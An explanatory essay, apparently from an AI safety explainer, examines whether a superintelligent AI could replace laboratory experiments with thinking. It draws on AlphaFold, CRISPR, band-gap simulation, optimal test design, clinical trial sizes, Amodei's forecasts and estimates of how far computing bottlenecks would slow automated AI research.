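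AISafety.info adds that becoming confident in a hypothesis often takes little more evidence than noticing it in the first place. Suppose the odds against a hypothesis start at a million to one. Twenty bits of evidence bring it to about even odds, and ten more bring it to about 1,000 to 1 in favor. Someone with good reason to single out the hypothesis therefore already has two-thirds of the evidence needed to reach that level of confidence.

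Drug development shows the weakness of this argument. Chemists choose each candidate drug from an enormous number of molecules, yet about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. The evidence for choosing them came mostly from cells and animals, and more of that evidence might not have revealed how patients would respond.

### Getting more out of existing data

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. Determining a structure in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scientists informally consider predictions that score about 90 comparable to experimental results. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for more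 than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had determined in half a century.

AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 of those experimental structures. It also uses passive data, the sequences of related proteins in other species, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve. But people know how accurate AlphaFold is only because experimenters determined the correct structures for the contest.

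In 2008 Kelly quoted, as an example of thinkism, a forecast that an AI would solve protein folding in a few hours. AlphaFold now predicts many protein structures in minutes, which partly supports the forecast, but it could do so only after decades of laboratory work, which supports Kelly. Because AlphaFold replaces a kind of experiment that people had already done many thousands of times, its success is weak evidence that calculation can replace experiments on questions where nobody has done any.

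Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives another example in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that people could make many more discoveries by making the right connections.

The history of CRISPR partly supports him. In 2005 three groups compared DNA sequences and noticed that pieces of CRISPR matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested that it protected bacteria against them. A better reasoner might have seen this as soon as the sequences were available. In 2007 researchers ran a controlled experiment in which they added and removed such pieces, and found that the bacteria's resistance to viruses changed. Much of the work that turned CRISPR into an editing tool also consisted of controlled experiments.

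### Simulating instead of testing

An observer who knows the laws that govern a system may be able to calculate what it will do. For example, physicists can in principle calculate a semiconductor's band gap from Schrödinger's equation alone, which they have had since 1926. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can help carry a current, and it determines the color of an LED.

In practice nobody can solve the equation exactly for most materials. One formula unit of table salt has 28 electrons. If each electron can be in any of ten positions along each of three axes, a full description needs 10<sup>84</sup> numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

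Physicists therefore use approximations. A fast one, called LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform cloud, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate one, called GW, grows with the fourth power. Suppose that with 100 electrons LDA takes a minute and GW takes 100 minutes. Larger systems would then take this long:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
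|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. A careful version of GW published in 2006 came much closer, but was still off by 7% for calcium oxide and 11% for zinc oxide. Physicists know the size of these errors because experimenters have measured the band gaps.

Researchers mostly use simulation to choose which materials to test. They run a fast, approximate calculation on thousands of possible materials, discard most of them, run a more accurate one on the rest, and then make and measure the few that remain. This can avoid most of the experiments but not the final ones. A superintelligence might find much better approximations, and nobody knows how accurate a fast one can be. But even a perfect calculation for pure silicon would not reveal the impurities in a particular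 piece of it.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, describes a more general obstacle. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if working through every step is the quickest way to find out what it will do. He trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, showing it the first half of each pattern and asking for the second. It continued the simple patterns correctly but got the complicated ones only roughly right.

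The network had only about 800,000 adjustable numbers, so its failure doesn't prove that no shortcut exists. Wolfram also relies on an unproved general principle about computation. He accepts that irreducible systems have "pockets" where short calculations work, and that science concentrates on these.

Even when a process is irreducible, someone who knows its rules and starting state can run the steps on a computer instead of doing an experiment. Experiments have the advantage when nature runs the steps faster than any available computer. A salt crystal settles into its lowest energy state without anyone having to store 10<sup>84</sup> numbers, so measuring the crystal may be the most efficient way to get the answer.

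Chaos also limits how far ahead calculation can predict. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. But Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that the existence of limits to prediction does not show that people are close to reaching them.

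### Choosing the most informative experiment

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 bottles of medicine is contaminated, and each is equally likely to be the one. A test shows whether a sample contains the contaminant. Finding it by testing one bottle at a time takes about 500 tests on average.

A better planner would mix drops from 500 bottles and test the mixture. Either result rules out half the bottles, so ten tests are enough. Nine cannot be, because nine yes-or-no results can form only 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 patterns, and the planner needs a different pattern for each of the 1,000 possibilities. In general, *k* yes-or-no experiments can always identify the right one of *N* hypotheses only if

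$$2^k\ge N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k\ge\log_2 N$$

If a test has probability *p* of coming out positive and makes no errors, the information it gives on average, in bits, is

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is at most one bit, and only when *p* is one-half. Testing a mixture from half the bottles gives one bit, while testing a single bottle gives about 0.011 bits, because the result will almost certainly be negative.

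Errors raise the minimum number of tests. If each test is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, it gives at most 0.53 bits of information, and identifying the bottle with 99% reliability takes at least 19 tests. Greater intelligence cannot lower these limits, but they still allow far fewer tests than checking the bottles one by one.

The limit of ten also depends on all 1,000 hypotheses being equally likely and on each experiment having only two possible results. If delivery records narrow the search to eight bottles, three tests are enough. An instrument that gave a different reading for each bottle could identify the right one in a single measurement. Planning cannot reduce the total information needed, whether it comes from records or measurements. Like Bayes' rule, the calculation works only if the right hypothesis is on the list.

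### Running experiments at the same time

All ten tests on the bottles can run at once if the planner numbers the bottles in binary, like the variables in the search for causal links, and makes one mixture for each digit.

Other problems require a choice between using fewer tests and finishing sooner. Suppose that a new material's melting point has 1,000 equally likely values. Each test holds a fresh sample at one temperature for a week and shows whether it melts. Running *m* tests at once divides the remaining range into *m* + 1 parts.

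| Weeks | Tests per week | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

A fast thinker with plenty of equipment might prefer the first row, even though it uses a hundred times as many tests as the last, because running more experiments would lead to discoveries sooner.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to a book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the Human Genome Project to show how clever people remove bottlenecks. The project finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, after mapping most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. It still depended on measurements, which these improvements made faster. The version finished in 2003 lacked about 8% of the genome, much of it repetitive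 DNA. The machines read DNA in short pieces, and those from repetitive regions could fit together in several ways. Researchers completed the sequence only in 2022, with machines that could read much longer pieces.

Some steps must also wait for earlier results. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No matter how many engineers join, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator would let them test more ideas in parallel, but someone has to build it first. Trammell concludes that the speed of automated research depends partly on how quickly such tools improve, which researchers have barely studied.

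### Choosing research that needs fewer tests

A planner can also look for a route to the same goal that needs less testing. Amodei notes that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. A standard formula for comparing two equal groups shows why this matters. If patients' results vary with standard deviation *s* and the drug changes the average by *d*, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

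$$n\approx 16\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

Suppose the standard deviation in patients' lung capacity is 200 milliliters. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about 256 patients if the drug preserves 50 milliliters, but only about 64 if it preserves 100. A better reasoner who found a drug twice as effective could therefore test it with a quarter as many patients.

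Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, shows how far AI has reduced the number of experiments so far. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule. It had found a candidate by early 2021, after about 18 months, and had made fewer than 80 molecules in the search. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The groups were small, so the true benefit remains uncertain.

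Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval, received a dose on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Approval would then come about nine years after the company chose the molecule. AI shortened the search, but most of the time has gone into finding out what the drug does in people.

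Engineers can sometimes avoid choosing between theories by building something that works whichever is true. The Yudkowsky and Soares supplement gives the example of GPS satellites designed to work whether or not Einstein was right about their clocks. On an early satellite, launched in 1977, engineers included a correction they could switch on from the ground. They first ran the clock without it for about 20 days, and the clock gained time at almost exactly the rate Einstein's theory predicted. The design spared them a second launch, but they still tested the theory.

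Skipping a test can let an expensive mistake go unnoticed. The makers of the Hubble Space Telescope polished its main mirror very precisely into the wrong shape because they had assembled a measuring device with one part 1.3 mm out of place. Two simpler devices showed the error, but the makers trusted the first device, which was more precise. Nobody tested the complete telescope on the ground, so astronomers discovered the fault only after its launch in 1990.

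### Amodei's forecast and its critics

Amodei proposes asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, as economists ask how much an extra worker helps. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, he argues, particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, so superintelligence might not help them much, except to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

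He is more optimistic about biology. He estimates that major discoveries, often new tools for measuring or changing living things, come about once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. He guesses that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

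If waiting for experiments takes up a share *w* of a project's time, making thinking instantaneous would let the project go at most 1/*w* times as fast. A project that spends a third of its time waiting could go at most three times as fast. So for AI to speed up biology tenfold, unless waiting takes up less than a tenth of biologists' time now, it would also have to shorten the experiments, run more of them in parallel or make some unnecessary. Amodei expects it to do all three.

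Some critics think Dario Amodei underestimates how far calculation and better planning can reduce the number of experiments. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks he describes. In the discussion of *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person argues that the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so once experiments have established them, further experiments mainly save computation. Others reply that a reasoner couldn't work out what a dog is from the laws alone, because it would also need to learn which of the countless arrangements of matter that physics allows exist on Earth.

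Biologists have already collected much of this information. Amodei's figures are guesses, as he says, and his critics don't offer a better way to estimate how many experiments a superintelligence would need.

### Estimates from AI research

AI companies provide a way to measure the trade-off between thinking and experiments, because their researchers test ideas with experiments on expensive computers. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. More thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress no matter how much thinking researchers do.

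A common formula makes this precise. Let *L* be the amount of thinking and *K* the computing power available for experiments, both equal to 1 today. If the two matter equally at the start, the speed of progress is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12L^{\rho}+\tfrac12K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \text{elasticity}=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

When ρ is negative, *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks toward zero as *L* grows, so with *K* fixed the speed can never exceed 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>.

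| Elasticity | ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the thinking | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 0 (as a limit) | 32 times | No limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured experiments by total computing power, the estimate was 2.58, which would mean that thinking could easily replace computing. When they instead counted how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra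 thinking is useless without more of these large experiments.

The two versions give different results because computing became much cheaper while the models became much larger, so each large experiment cost more. The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of how much computing went into research, so they assumed it was always one-third of the amount used for training. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

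Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that thinking can replace more computing than estimates from other industries suggest. Those estimates would cap the speed of progress at between 2 and 100 times today's, but they describe the effect of a factory hiring more workers rather than its workers becoming smarter. Researchers could also learn from smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early. An experiment on a neural network is itself a calculation, so an unlimited supply of thinkers could in principle work through it in their heads. Cell biologists can't replace their experiments this way, so thought may replace experiments more easily in AI research than in most other fields.

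In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the estimates of 2.58 and −0.10 inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare the teams' progress. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest using AI workers in place of people, or asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
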